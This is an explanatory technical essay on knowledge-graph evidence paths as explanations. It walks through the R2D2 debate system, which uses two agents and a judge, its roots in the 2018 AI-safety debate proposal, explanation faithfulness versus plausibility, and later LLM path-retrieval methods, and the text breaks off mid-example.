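# Evidence paths as explanations: what convinces a trained judge and what helps a human user

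## Knowledge graphs, evidence paths and three ways an explanation can succeed

An evidence path is a short chain of facts that an AI system offers as a reason for or against a claim. The facts come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and other things. A trained model called the judge reads the chain and scores the claim as true or false. Most machine learning on knowledge graphs outputs only a number. Chains of facts are appealing because a person can read them, check them and decide whether to reject them.

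In practice the chain can be baffling. *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which two trained models pick paths for opposite sides of a claim. For the claim that Nelson Mandela was an actor, the supporting path had two facts: Mandela has a friend, Naomi Campbell, and Campbell has dated Leonardo DiCaprio. Neither fact mentions Mandela's work, and most people will not see why they support the claim. The judge can still treat the path as evidence, probably because its input includes learned numbers for Campbell and DiCaprio that encode facts the path does not show. Whether this makes the path a bad explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

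### Facts as links

Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Knowledge Graphs* that the definition of a knowledge graph is still contentious, and they adopt a broad one: a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes for entities and edges for the relations between them. For example, "Santiago is the capital of Chile" becomes a node for Santiago, a node for Chile and an edge labelled "capital of" from Santiago to Chile.

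Each such fact is a *triple* of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Richard Feynman, livedInLocation, Queens). The order matters because the relation runs from the subject to the object. Many systems therefore add an inverse of every relation so that a search can also run backwards, from Queens to the people who lived there.

A *hop* is one step along an edge, such as the step from Feynman to Queens. A *path* is a chain of hops. Hildebrandt and colleagues give this two-hop path in support of the claim that Feynman was a US national:

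$$(\text{Feynman}, \text{nationality}, \text{USA}) \leftarrow (\text{Feynman}, \text{livedInLocation}, \text{Queens}) \wedge (\text{Queens}, \text{locatedIn}, \text{USA})$$

The arrow means "rests on" and the wedge means "and". The notation comes from *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which requires a path to start at the claim's subject and end at its object. The Feynman path does that. The Mandela path starts at Mandela but ends at DiCaprio and never includes the node for "Actor", which is largely why it reads like an unfinished argument. Debate systems of this kind allow such paths because the judge, rather than a rule about endpoints, determines what counts as support.

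*Triple classification* is the task of deciding whether a stated fact is true. Given (Nelson Mandela, hasProfession, Actor), the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into "true" or "false". In link prediction, the model fills in a missing part of the triple. Given (Bob Seger, instrument, ?), it should return "piano". A classifier can also do link prediction by scoring every candidate object and ranking them.

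An *embedding* is the list of numbers a model learns to represent an entity or a relation. "Piano" might become a list of 64 numbers, none of which has a meaning that anyone could look up. TransE, a well-known method, adds the subject's list to the relation's list and checks how close the sum is to the object's list. Suppose each list has only two numbers, with Paris as (2, 1) and "capital of" as (1, −3). The sum is (3, −2). If training has placed France near (3, −2) and Peru near (−4, 5), then "Paris is the capital of France" scores high and "Paris is the capital of Peru" scores low.

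### A missing fact is an unknown fact

These models exist largely because the graphs are incomplete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) lists the common causes. The websites and books used to build a graph are themselves incomplete, some sources exist only in print or on web pages that no link reaches, extraction software misses plainly visible statements, and human editors run out of time.

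Knowledge graphs often lack even basic facts. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that 71% of the people in Freebase, a large graph of that period, had no place of birth. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) uses a snapshot from 6 August 2026 covering about 6.5 million people in Wikidata, the volunteer-edited graph that serves Wikipedia. About 64% had no birthplace statement, and only 38% had a citizenship statement. The exact percentages deserve some caution because this is a single-author preprint, but the birthplace figure is roughly in line with the older one.

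Under the *closed-world assumption*, a system treats absent facts as false. This is sensible for a company's payroll, where anyone not on the list is not an employee. Under the *open-world assumption*, which large public graphs use, absent facts are treated as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example graph in which Marie Curie's only citizenship is Polish. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". This caution is justified because the graph is incomplete: Curie also held Russian and French citizenship. They define a graph's recall as the share of true facts it contains, so this graph's recall for Curie's citizenships is one third.

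A drawback of the open-world reading is that a fact's absence from the graph can never justify a "no" on its own. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a graph with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. Asked whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, the system has to answer "maybe" unless it holds another fact that rules him out.

This puts evidence paths against a claim at a disadvantage. Graphs store almost only positive statements, partly because the list of things that are not the case is practically endless. A path for a claim can therefore consist of facts that point towards it, while a path against it has to suggest an alternative. In the Mandela debate, for example, no triple in the graph stated that Mandela was not an actor, so the opposing path gave his profession as lawyer and added that a barrister is a kind of lawyer. This path is more sensible than the one through Campbell, but it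 doesn't settle the question, since many people have had two professions.

### Why paths, and for whom

An embedding model can fill many of these gaps, but it gives the user a score without explaining where the score came from. Hildebrandt and colleagues set out to remove this drawback. They argue that a user who can see a path can trace the judge's decision back to the facts behind it, overrule it or ask for more arguments. Lv and colleagues say that paths are also useful to people who maintain a graph, because an inferred triple is safe to add if the path behind it is reasonable. An embedding model and a path model may both answer "piano" for Bob Seger, but only the path model also returns a path that a maintainer can inspect.

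That argument holds only if the path is reasonable, which the format does not guarantee. Lv and colleagues describe a model that correctly predicted that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes. Its path ran through Los Angeles, where many people are both born and die. Natural causes are the most common manner of death, so the path leads to the right answer for most people, but it has nothing to do with how Connors died. Some models that compute over paths also don't return one that a person could follow. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) describes path-reasoning graph neural networks, a newer family that predicts missing links very well, and calls interpreting their predictions an open problem.

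A path also goes to both a judge and a user, in different forms. The judge is a trained model that takes in the embeddings of the path's entities and relations and returns a score. The user, who has to understand or check the decision, reads the names on the path (Mandela, friend, Campbell). During training, the judge's scores determine which paths the system learns to produce. The user has no part in training, although the paths are supposed to be readable to her.

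### Plausible, faithful, useful

Researchers have several standards for a good explanation, and treating them as one causes much confusion. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the basic distinction between *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. People can rate a path's plausibility by reading it, but not its faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness has to intervene on the model, for example by deleting the supposedly important evidence and rerunning the model to see whether its decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they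 prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

*Usefulness* is how much an explanation improves a person's own decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this precise by insisting on a specified decision: a set of possible actions $a$, a state of the world $s$ that the person does not know, and a payoff $u(a,s)$ for each combination. For a path, usefulness then comes to

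$$\mathbb{E}[u(a_{\text{with path}}, s)] - \mathbb{E}[u(a_{\text{without path}}, s)].$$

Suppose a graph editor earns 1 point for adding a true triple, loses 1 for adding a false one and gets 0 for leaving a triple out. If she averages 0.5 points per claim without paths and 0.6 with them, the paths are worth 0.1 points per claim to her. This value could be different for another editor or with another penalty for mistakes.

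Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the model's full input and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed only from those two things. Any benefit has to come from the limits of real readers. For example, FB15k-237, the benchmark knowledge graph that the Mandela path came from, holds 310,116 triples, and no editor will read through them to find the two that bear on a claim.

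Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats these three qualities as complementary, each needing its own evaluation, and calls usefulness "utility". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) likewise describes scenarios in which an explanation has only one of the two qualities in its title. A path can have any one of the three alone, as some invented cases show.

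A system claims that Ada Lund is Norwegian and supports this with a path from Lund to her birthplace, Bergen, and from Bergen to Norway. Anyone would find the path plausible. But it isn't faithful, because the judge has learned to answer "true" to almost any nationality claim that mentions Norway, and its score stays at 0.9 when an engineer deletes the path or replaces Bergen with Lima. It also isn't useful to the user, who has Lund's passport on the desk and would have accepted the claim anyway.

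Now suppose the claim is that Tomas Reyes is a dentist, and the path runs from Reyes to his employer and then to the employer's headquarters in Dover. Removing the path lowers the judge's score from 0.9 to 0.2, so the decision did depend on it. Several dentists in the training data had employers based in Dover. The path makes no sense to the user, so she ignores it and looks Reyes up in the dental register, as she would have done without it. The explanation is faithful but does not succeed in either of the other two ways.

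An explanation can be useful without succeeding in either of the other two ways. Suppose a judge works from embeddings alone, and a separate program attaches a random walk through the graph to each decision. The walk stops when it runs out of new edges, so entities with few recorded facts get short walks. The judge also makes most of its mistakes on those entities. After twenty or so claims with feedback, a user notices that decisions with short walks tend to be wrong, checks those by hand and makes fewer errors than before. The walks helped her even though they gave her no reasons and played no part in the judge's scores. Jacovi and Goldberg use a similar thought experiment, in which a program highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with these highlights, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better human decisions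 are not evidence of faithfulness.

Which failure matters most depends on the setting. Jacovi and Goldberg single out recidivism prediction, where a human judge in a criminal court sees a model's forecast with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing on the page would prompt the judge to doubt it. An editor of a film database might reasonably care only about whether she adds the right facts. The Mandela path is less worrying than the courtroom case in one respect, since a reader who sees no reason in a path is unlikely to trust it too much.

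### Legibility

A fourth notion is legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls reasoning legible when it is so clear and easy to check that a reader would spot any errors. The reader must therefore accept good arguments and reject bad ones that look similar. The paper treats legibility as separate from explainability, because an accurate account of how a model reasoned can be far too complicated to check, and a solution can be easy to check whatever process produced it.

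*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses "legible" more loosely, for reasoning that a person can follow even if it is confused or takes wrong turns. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that earlier work defines the term inconsistently. A fluent path containing a false fact is legible in the looser sense because it is easy to follow, but it is legible in the stricter sense only if the reader can find the false fact. The stricter sense, how easily a reader can check an output and spot its errors, is the one that matters for a user who can overrule a judge.

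A hypothetical case from *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is useful. Suppose the judge rejects the triple (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), and one of the paths says that Obama was born in Kenya, which the graph took from an unreliable website. That path may be faithful, and it is plausible to somebody who knows nothing about Obama. But it is wrong, and a user can find the error by looking up his birthplace. When she changes it to Hawaii, the judge's answer changes too.

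To check a path, a user has to verify each hop and decide whether the hops, if true, give a reason for the claim. In the Obama case, the error is in a hop, so she can find it. In the Mandela case, she could confirm his friendship with Campbell and Campbell's relationship with DiCaprio in a few minutes, but she would be no closer to knowing whether the judge had a good reason, because the path doesn't include the step from those two facts to "actor".

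## How two agents and a judge debate a fact on a knowledge graph

The Campbell path came from R2D2 ("Reveal Relations using Debate Dynamics"), which Hildebrandt and colleagues published in 2020. The system is still worth studying step by step because it is small enough to understand completely, though language models now do much of the work of finding paths through graphs.

### The 2018 proposal

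The debate format comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the agents still disagree, rather than compare everything about Alaska and Bali. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

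They also give a theoretical argument. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but Alice also has to state the count for the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. After about twenty halvings the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If both agents play perfectly, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by debate. A judge who just checks one agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, which computer scientists believe to be a smaller class.

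Irving and colleagues ran only one experiment, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of each image. They trained it in advance on randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it then named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. Next, two debaters with access to the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each had to name its digit before the first move. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each move by trying thousands of continuations and picking the best one according to the judge's own scores.

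The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. This is a fairly strict measure, because a win on an image required beating all nine possible lies. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the six-pixel figure fell to 74.4%. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post about the same work, offers the intuition that an image probably contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to a lie. If the digit is a 5 and the liar reveals the curve at the bottom to suggest a 6, the honest debater can reveal pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

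A debater in this game can choose which pixels to show but can't lie about them. R2D2 has the same restriction, because every hop of a path has to be an edge in the graph. But Irving and colleagues trained their judge beforehand and then left it fixed. They warned that training the judge and the agents together would be a particularly bad test of debate, since it requires knowing the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to do without. R2D2 does train them together, which is reasonable for classifying triples because there are plenty of labelled examples. However, good results for R2D2 are therefore not much evidence for the 2018 proposal.

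### Two agents walk from the subject

A debate in R2D2 starts with a query triple, such as (Richard Feynman, nationality, USA), which both agents receive in full. The supporting agent always argues that the triple is true and the opposing agent that it is false, so one of them has to defend a falsehood in every debate. In the 2018 proposal, neither agent has to do this, because agents choose their own answers and may agree.

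Each agent begins at the subject's node. At every step it can follow any edge out of its current node or stay where it is. A recurrent network (an LSTM) keeps a running summary $h_t$ of the query and of the agent's own earlier steps, and the agent turns this summary into a probability for each available hop:

$$d_t = \text{softmax}\big(A_t\, W_2\, \text{ReLU}(W_1 h_t)\big)$$

The rows of $A_t$ represent the available hops, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The agent then draws a hop at random from these probabilities, so two debates about the same claim can produce different paths. From Feynman, for example, the agent might have a 40% chance of going to Queens and a 5% chance of going to a colleague.

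Each path starts at the subject and ends after two hops. In each round, the supporting agent presents a path and then the opposing agent presents one. A debate in R2D2 has three rounds, so it yields six paths. Hildebrandt and colleagues illustrate the format with the claim that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. The supporting agent argues that he played for the Chicago Bulls, an NBA team, and the opposing agent answers that he had a role in *Space Jam*, a children's film. In the next round, the supporting agent brings up the Washington Wizards, and the opposing agent brings up the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team.

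In R2D2's published formulas, neither agent responds to the other. Each agent's summary covers only the query and its own steps. In the holiday example, Bob could answer the passport objection because he had heard it, but R2D2's opposing agent would have brought up the White Sox with the same probability whatever the supporting agent had found. R2D2 is therefore closer to two lawyers filing separate briefs than to the debates of 2018, and it lacks the mechanism that narrowed the dispute about primes to a single number.

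### What the judge computes

The judge has its own embeddings for entities and relations, separate from the agents'. For each path, it joins the embeddings of the two hops (a relation and an entity for each) with the embeddings of the query's relation and object. On FB15k-237, where an embedding has 64 numbers, this makes a list of 6 × 64 = 384 numbers. A neural network $f$ reduces the list to 64 numbers. If $\tau_n^{(i)}$ stands for the path that agent $i$ found in round $n$, and $q^J$ for the judge's embeddings of the query's relation and object, then

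$$y_n^{(i)} = f\big([\tau_n^{(i)},\, q^J]\big).$$

The judge adds up the results for all six paths and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$t_\tau = \sigma\Big(w^\top\, \text{ReLU}\Big(W \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{n=1}^{3} y_n^{(i)}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $W$ and $w$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Hildebrandt and colleagues use separate validation data to choose the cut-off for classifying a fact as true.

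Because the judge only adds the paths together, their order doesn't matter, and its input doesn't show which agent supplied each path. Hildebrandt and colleagues also tried a judge that ran a recurrent network over each path, but accuracy and argument quality both got worse.

The query's subject is deliberately left out of $q^J$, so that the judge has to decide from the agents' paths rather than from what its embedding of Feynman already encodes. The digit classifier similarly got the revealed pixels but not the whole image. So if somebody else had the same six paths as Feynman, the judge would give exactly the same score to the claim that this person is American. Under the formulas, however, the subject's embedding still enters the judge's input if an agent stays at the subject's node for its first hop, because that hop's entity is then the subject.

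### The Feynman debate

In the published example for Feynman, the supporting agent found the path through Queens to the USA. The opposing agent went from Feynman to "Russian people", his recorded ethnicity, and then to the Republic of Tajikistan, one of the places where Russian people live according to the graph.

For the supporting path, the judge's network receives embeddings for "lived in", Queens, "located in" and USA, followed by "nationality" and USA from the query. The path ends at the query's object, so the same embedding appears twice, a pattern that a network can easily learn to score highly. In the opposing path, the first hop is the strongest evidence, since somebody with Russian ethnicity may well have Russian nationality. Tajikistan adds almost nothing for a human reader. The two paths don't contradict each other, because a person can live in Queens and be of Russian descent.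 The opposing path only offers a different nationality, as paths against a claim usually have to.

To reward the agents, the judge also scores each path by itself:

$$t_n^{(i)} = w^\top\, \text{ReLU}\big(W f([\tau_n^{(i)},\, q^J])\big)$$

$$R_n^{(i)} = \begin{cases} t_n^{(i)} & \text{for the supporting agent} \\ -t_n^{(i)} & \text{for the opposing agent} \end{cases}$$

This score does not pass through a sigmoid, so it can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the judge gives the Queens path 2.0 and the Tajikistan path −0.5. The supporting agent earns 2.0 and the opposing agent earns 0.5. If the judge had given the Tajikistan path 0.3, the opposing agent would have lost 0.3 for finding evidence that helped the other side.

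Each agent's reward depends only on its own paths, which also differs from the 2018 game, where one side could gain only at the other's expense. Without the ReLU step, the separate scores would simply add up, so the invented scores 2.0 and −0.5 would give a total of 1.5 and a final score of about 0.82. With it, the judge's score for two paths together can differ from the sum of their separate scores, so a path's reward only approximates how much that path contributed to the decision.

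### Training on true and nearly true facts

A knowledge graph holds almost no false statements, so Hildebrandt and colleagues had to make some. For each triple, they replaced the object with another entity that appears as an object of the same relation, and checked that the result was not in the graph. From (Feynman, nationality, USA) they could get (Feynman, nationality, Norway), but not (Feynman, nationality, piano), because no one in the graph has "piano" as a nationality. A simple type check would rule out the piano triple, and they didn't want to train on such easy cases.

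The disadvantage is that a triple missing from the graph may still be true. If the graph lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie, this method could produce "Marie Curie, citizenship, France" and label it false. The validation and test sets contain false triples made in the same way, so an unknown share of the judge's apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

The judge learns from these labels in the ordinary supervised way. With $\phi(q)$ equal to 1 for a true triple and 0 for a false one, the standard cross-entropy loss is

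$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\big[\phi(q)\log t_\tau + (1-\phi(q))\log(1-t_\tau)\big].$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the triple is true and about 2.3 if it is false. In the paper, this equation has no minus sign and ends with $(1-\log t_\tau)$. This must be a misprint, since minimising that version would push the scores of true triples towards 0 and of false triples towards 1.

Nobody has labeled which hops are right, so the agents learn by reinforcement, using a method called REINFORCE. The agents play 20 debates for each training triple, and REINFORCE makes hops more likely if they led to higher rewards than usual and less likely if they led to lower ones. An extra term in the objective rewards variety, so that an agent doesn't settle on one route too early.

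An untrained judge would give meaningless rewards, so Hildebrandt and colleagues first train the judge while keeping the agents frozen. The agents wander more or less at random at this stage and don't yet argue for their sides. The researchers argue that this does little harm because even aimless paths contain features that help the judge tell true triples from false ones. They then alternate between training the agents and training the judge. The agents learn to choose paths that the current judge scores highly, and the judge then adjusts to the agents' new paths.

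### How well it works

Hildebrandt and colleagues compared R2D2 with five embedding methods on two benchmark graphs. Since there is one false triple for each true one, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. On FB15k-237, which covers people, films, sport and places, R2D2's accuracy was 0.751, and that of the best embedding method, DistMult, was 0.739. R2D2's lead was larger on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.86 against 0.789), which measures how well the scores separate true from false triples across all cut-offs. In an earlier trial covering only gender, profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion, R2D2 classified 82.4% of triples correctly, perhaps because these relations are easier to support with a path than most.

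On WN18RR, a graph of relations between word meanings, R2D2 scored 0.726 against 0.804 for DistMult. Hildebrandt and colleagues say this is probably because the graph is sparse. It has 93,003 triples for 40,943 entities, or roughly two per entity, against about 21 in FB15k-237, so the agents often have little to choose from. The plain system's result contradicts the paper's conclusion that R2D2 beats every baseline on both graphs. On WN18RR, that conclusion holds only for a version that starts from pre-trained embeddings, and even that version only ties with DistMult on accuracy.

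They also used R2D2 for link prediction. On a subset of FB15k-237, it performed about as well as MINERVA, an earlier system in which a single agent walks from the subject towards the answer. On Hetionet, a biomedical graph of genes, diseases and drug compounds, it ranked the right answer in its top ten 45.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for MINERVA. MINERVA ranked the right answer first slightly more often.

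So requiring the judge to decide from paths lowers accuracy only slightly on a dense graph but considerably on a sparse one, at least compared with the embedding methods of the time. In testing, R2D2 played 50 debates for each triple and averaged the scores, so the accuracy figures rest on up to 300 paths per claim, while a user who reads one debate sees only six.

To find out whether the agents push the judge in opposite directions, Hildebrandt and colleagues trained R2D2 with both agents and then ignored one of them during testing. With only the supporting agent's paths, the judge classified 18.8% more triples as true. With only the opposing agent's paths, it classified 70.2% fewer as true. A test of faithfulness needs this kind of intervention, and the results give good reason to think the judge's decisions depend on the paths.

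The test is less reassuring about the quality of the arguments. If half of 100 triples are true, a judge that calls 50 of the 100 true when it sees both agents' paths would call only about 15 true when it sees only the opposing agent's. It would therefore reject at least 35 of the 50 triples that are actually true. Paths chosen by an agent that argues "false" are apparently enough to make the judge reject most true claims. The test can't distinguish a judge that weighs the content of the paths from one that reacts to some other pattern in what each agent tends to pick.

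### Path evidence in 2025 and 2026

Most systems that produce path evidence today are built around a language model, and most answer questions instead of classifying triples. The language model reads the paths as text and writes the answer, so it does the judge's job. *Reliable Reasoning Path* (2025) uses about the simplest form of this. It lists the paths in the prompt in order of importance and instructs the model to derive the simplest possible answer from them.

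These systems differ mainly in how they find the paths. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main approaches. In Reasoning on Graphs, a language model first writes a plan, a sequence of relations such as "employer, then headquarters", and a program then looks up matching paths in the graph. In Think-on-Graph, the model explores one step at a time and decides after each step whether to continue or to answer. If it reaches the step limit, it can answer from its training instead, so the path may not be the source of the answer. GNN-RAG uses a graph neural network to propose likely answers and extract the shortest paths to them for the language model to read.

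More recent methods try to reduce computation and noise, since a question can have a huge number of candidate paths. *PathMind* (2025) retrieves part of the graph and ranks its paths by importance before the language model receives any of them. *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (2025) matches relation plans to paths without a neural encoder, then calls a language model once to get the answer and an explanation based on the paths.

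Reinforcement learning has also come back, but with a different reward. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, first train a language model on worked examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from Google. They then reward it for correct answers and, in a later stage, also for mentioning the right path:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{path}}$$

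$R_{\text{outcome}}$ measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of $R_{\text{path}}$, the share of triples in a reference path whose subject, relation and object all appear in the model's reasoning. If the reference path has two triples and the reasoning mentions only one, $R_{\text{path}}$ is 0.5. If a dataset has no reference paths, a program collects every short path between the question's entities and the answer, and a language model discards those that don't fit the question.

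With that filter, Yan and colleagues reward only paths that another model has accepted as relevant to the question, whereas R2D2 rewards an agent for any path that sways the judge, including the one through Campbell. Their model can still earn the reward by mentioning the right triples without relying on them. On ComplexWebQuestions, a benchmark of questions that need several hops, their version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 86.6% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5, a much larger model, got 74.1% with the same questions and graphs. On the easier WebQSP benchmark, their model beat the best earlier method by only 0.1 percentage points.

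Research on debate meanwhile developed separately. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) returns to debates in ordinary language and describes a problem from earlier experiments, in which a debater on the wrong side can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest side has no short reply. R2D2's limit of two hops prevents this, but it doesn't prevent short, puzzling arguments. The question-answering systems look for paths that lead to an answer and have no clear counterpart to R2D2's opposing agent.

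A language model may also write down a path that the graph doesn't contain. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) prevents this by storing the graph's paths in a trie, a branching structure in which every route from the root spells out one valid path. While the model writes a path, the trie blocks any next word that would leave the graph. The resulting path consists of recorded facts, but it may not be relevant. For example, the trie would allow the Campbell path because both of its hops are in the graph.

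A model can also answer correctly with a path that doesn't match the graph. Liu and colleagues point to an experiment with this method on ComplexWebQuestions, in which removing the constraint hardly changed how often the model answered correctly, but far fewer of the paths it gave for its correct answers matched the graph.

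## What the judge's embeddings contain that the path does not show

Hildebrandt and colleagues read through R2D2's paths and found that most were reasonable but quite a few made no intuitive sense. They conjecture that this is because an entity's embedding can encode its *neighbourhood*, meaning the other entities that the graph links it to. The judge learns this information during training, while the user sees only the entity's name. If the conjecture is right, the Campbell path is a passable argument, but it doesn't show the user the most important parts.

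### The Mandela argument in full

Written out with nothing left unsaid, the case for Mandela being an actor has five premises:

1. Mandela has a friend, Naomi Campbell.
2. Campbell has dated Leonardo DiCaprio.
3. Campbell is an actor.
4. DiCaprio is an actor.
5. Friends tend to share a profession.

The path contains only premises 1 and 2. Premises 3 and 4 are in FB15k-237, as Hildebrandt and colleagues point out, but the user has to know them already. Most people know that DiCaprio is an actor, but fewer would think of Campbell as one, since she is famous as a model. Premise 5, which the paper calls social homophily, isn't in the graph.

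The argument makes sense once premises 3 and 5 are added, because Mandela has a friend who acts and friends often do the same work. It is still weak, but a reader can see why it might count as evidence. DiCaprio's role is still less clear, because premise 5 is about friends and he is not Mandela's friend. He could matter if people also tend to date within their profession, which would make Campbell more likely to act, but the graph already records that she does.

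The missing premises include both facts and a statistical regularity. A program could print a fact such as "Campbell is an actor" under the path, and tools exist that recover such facts. But no triple contains the regularity that friends tend to share a profession. If the judge uses it, it must be in the relation embeddings or the weights of the judge's network. The conjecture about neighbourhoods therefore covers only part of what the user lacks, and a user given all four facts would still have to guess the regularity.

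### How a neighbourhood gets into a vector

TransE shows most simply how facts about an entity end up in its embedding. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, start with random vectors and adjust them so that subject plus relation comes to lie near object for the true triples. For each true triple $(h, \ell, t)$, they make a false one $(h', \ell, t')$ by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity. The loss for the pair is

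$$\big[\gamma + d(h+\ell,\, t) - d(h'+\ell,\, t')\big]_+$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $\gamma$ is a margin, and the plus sign means that negative results count as zero. Suppose the margin is 1 and the true triple has a distance of 0.5. If the false triple has a distance of 3, the loss is zero and the vectors don't change. If the false triple has a distance of only 0.7, the loss is 0.8, and training moves the vectors to reduce the true triple's distance and increase the false one's.

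TransE gives each entity one vector and uses it whether the entity is a subject or an object, so all of an entity's facts affect the same few numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "profession" is (2, 0) and "Actor" is (3, 1). For "Campbell, profession, Actor" to fit, Campbell has to be near (1, 1), and so does DiCaprio. If "Lawyer" is (3, −1), lawyers end up near (1, −1). A network that receives only Campbell's vector can then classify her as an actor from that vector's position.

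The vectors can also encode the regularity about friends. If the graph records friendships in both directions, then Mandela plus "friend" has to be near Campbell, and Campbell plus "friend" has to be near Mandela. This is possible only if the vector for "friend" is close to zero, which puts friends close to each other. The vector for someone with many actor friends therefore moves towards (1, 1), whatever their profession.

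An embedding blends the facts about an entity into one vector, and some of that information gets lost. Campbell is also a model, which pulls her vector towards a different spot, and an average entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 43 triples. On FB15k, the larger benchmark from which FB15k-237 derives, TransE ranked the right entity in its top ten for 47.1% of unseen triples. That is impressive with almost 15,000 entities to choose from, but the embeddings are far from a complete record of which entities are linked and how.

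Other embedding methods absorb neighbourhoods as well. Chen, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ReFactor GNNs*, proved this for DistMult, which scores a triple by multiplying its three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. They showed that each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the vector $\phi[v]$ of an entity $v$ as follows:

$$\phi[v] \;\leftarrow\; \phi[v] + \alpha \sum_{(r,w)} m[v,r,w] \;-\; \beta\, n[v]$$

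The sum runs over the entity's links. Each message $m[v,r,w]$ is the neighbour's vector multiplied by the relation's vector (and scaled down if the link points towards $v$), $n[v]$ is a correction that involves the rest of the graph, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. In one step, Campbell's vector takes in some information from DiCaprio's. In the next, it takes in some of what DiCaprio's vector received from his neighbours. After $t$ steps, it can contain information from $t$ hops away.

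Neither result transfers directly to the system that produced the Campbell path. Plain R2D2 doesn't train its judge to predict links. Under the published formulas, the true and false labels affect Campbell's vector only when she is on a path or is the object of a claim. The vector reflects how claims tend to turn out when a path runs through her, so it could encode "people linked to Campbell are often actors" rather than "Campbell is an actor". Either would make the path persuasive to the judge, but if the vector encoded only the first, printing Campbell's profession under the path would misstate why the path persuaded the judge.

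### What each reader receives

For a two-hop path with 64-number embeddings, the user and the judge receive the following:

| | User | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Person the claim is about | The name "Nelson Mandela" | Nothing |
| Path | Two short facts | 256 numbers: 64 each for "friend", Campbell, "dated" and DiCaprio |
| Rest of the claim | "has the profession actor" | 128 numbers: 64 each for "profession" and "Actor" |

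The user doesn't see whatever the judge's 384 numbers encode beyond the names. The judge also lacks information that the user has, because Hildebrandt and colleagues withhold the subject's embedding from it. The user knows that Mandela was a lawyer and a president, and finds it absurd to infer his profession from his friends. The judge scores a claim about an unnamed person whose friend Naomi Campbell dated Leonardo DiCaprio, and many people would say that such a person could well be an actor. Part of the path's strangeness therefore comes from what the user already knows about Mandela, and adding facts about Campbell would not remove that part.

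An example with invented numbers shows how much a hidden coordinate can do. Suppose one coordinate of every entity's embedding measures closeness to acting, and that it is 0.8 for Campbell and 1.0 for DiCaprio. The judge takes the mean for the two entities on the path and computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(4 \times \text{mean} - 2)$$

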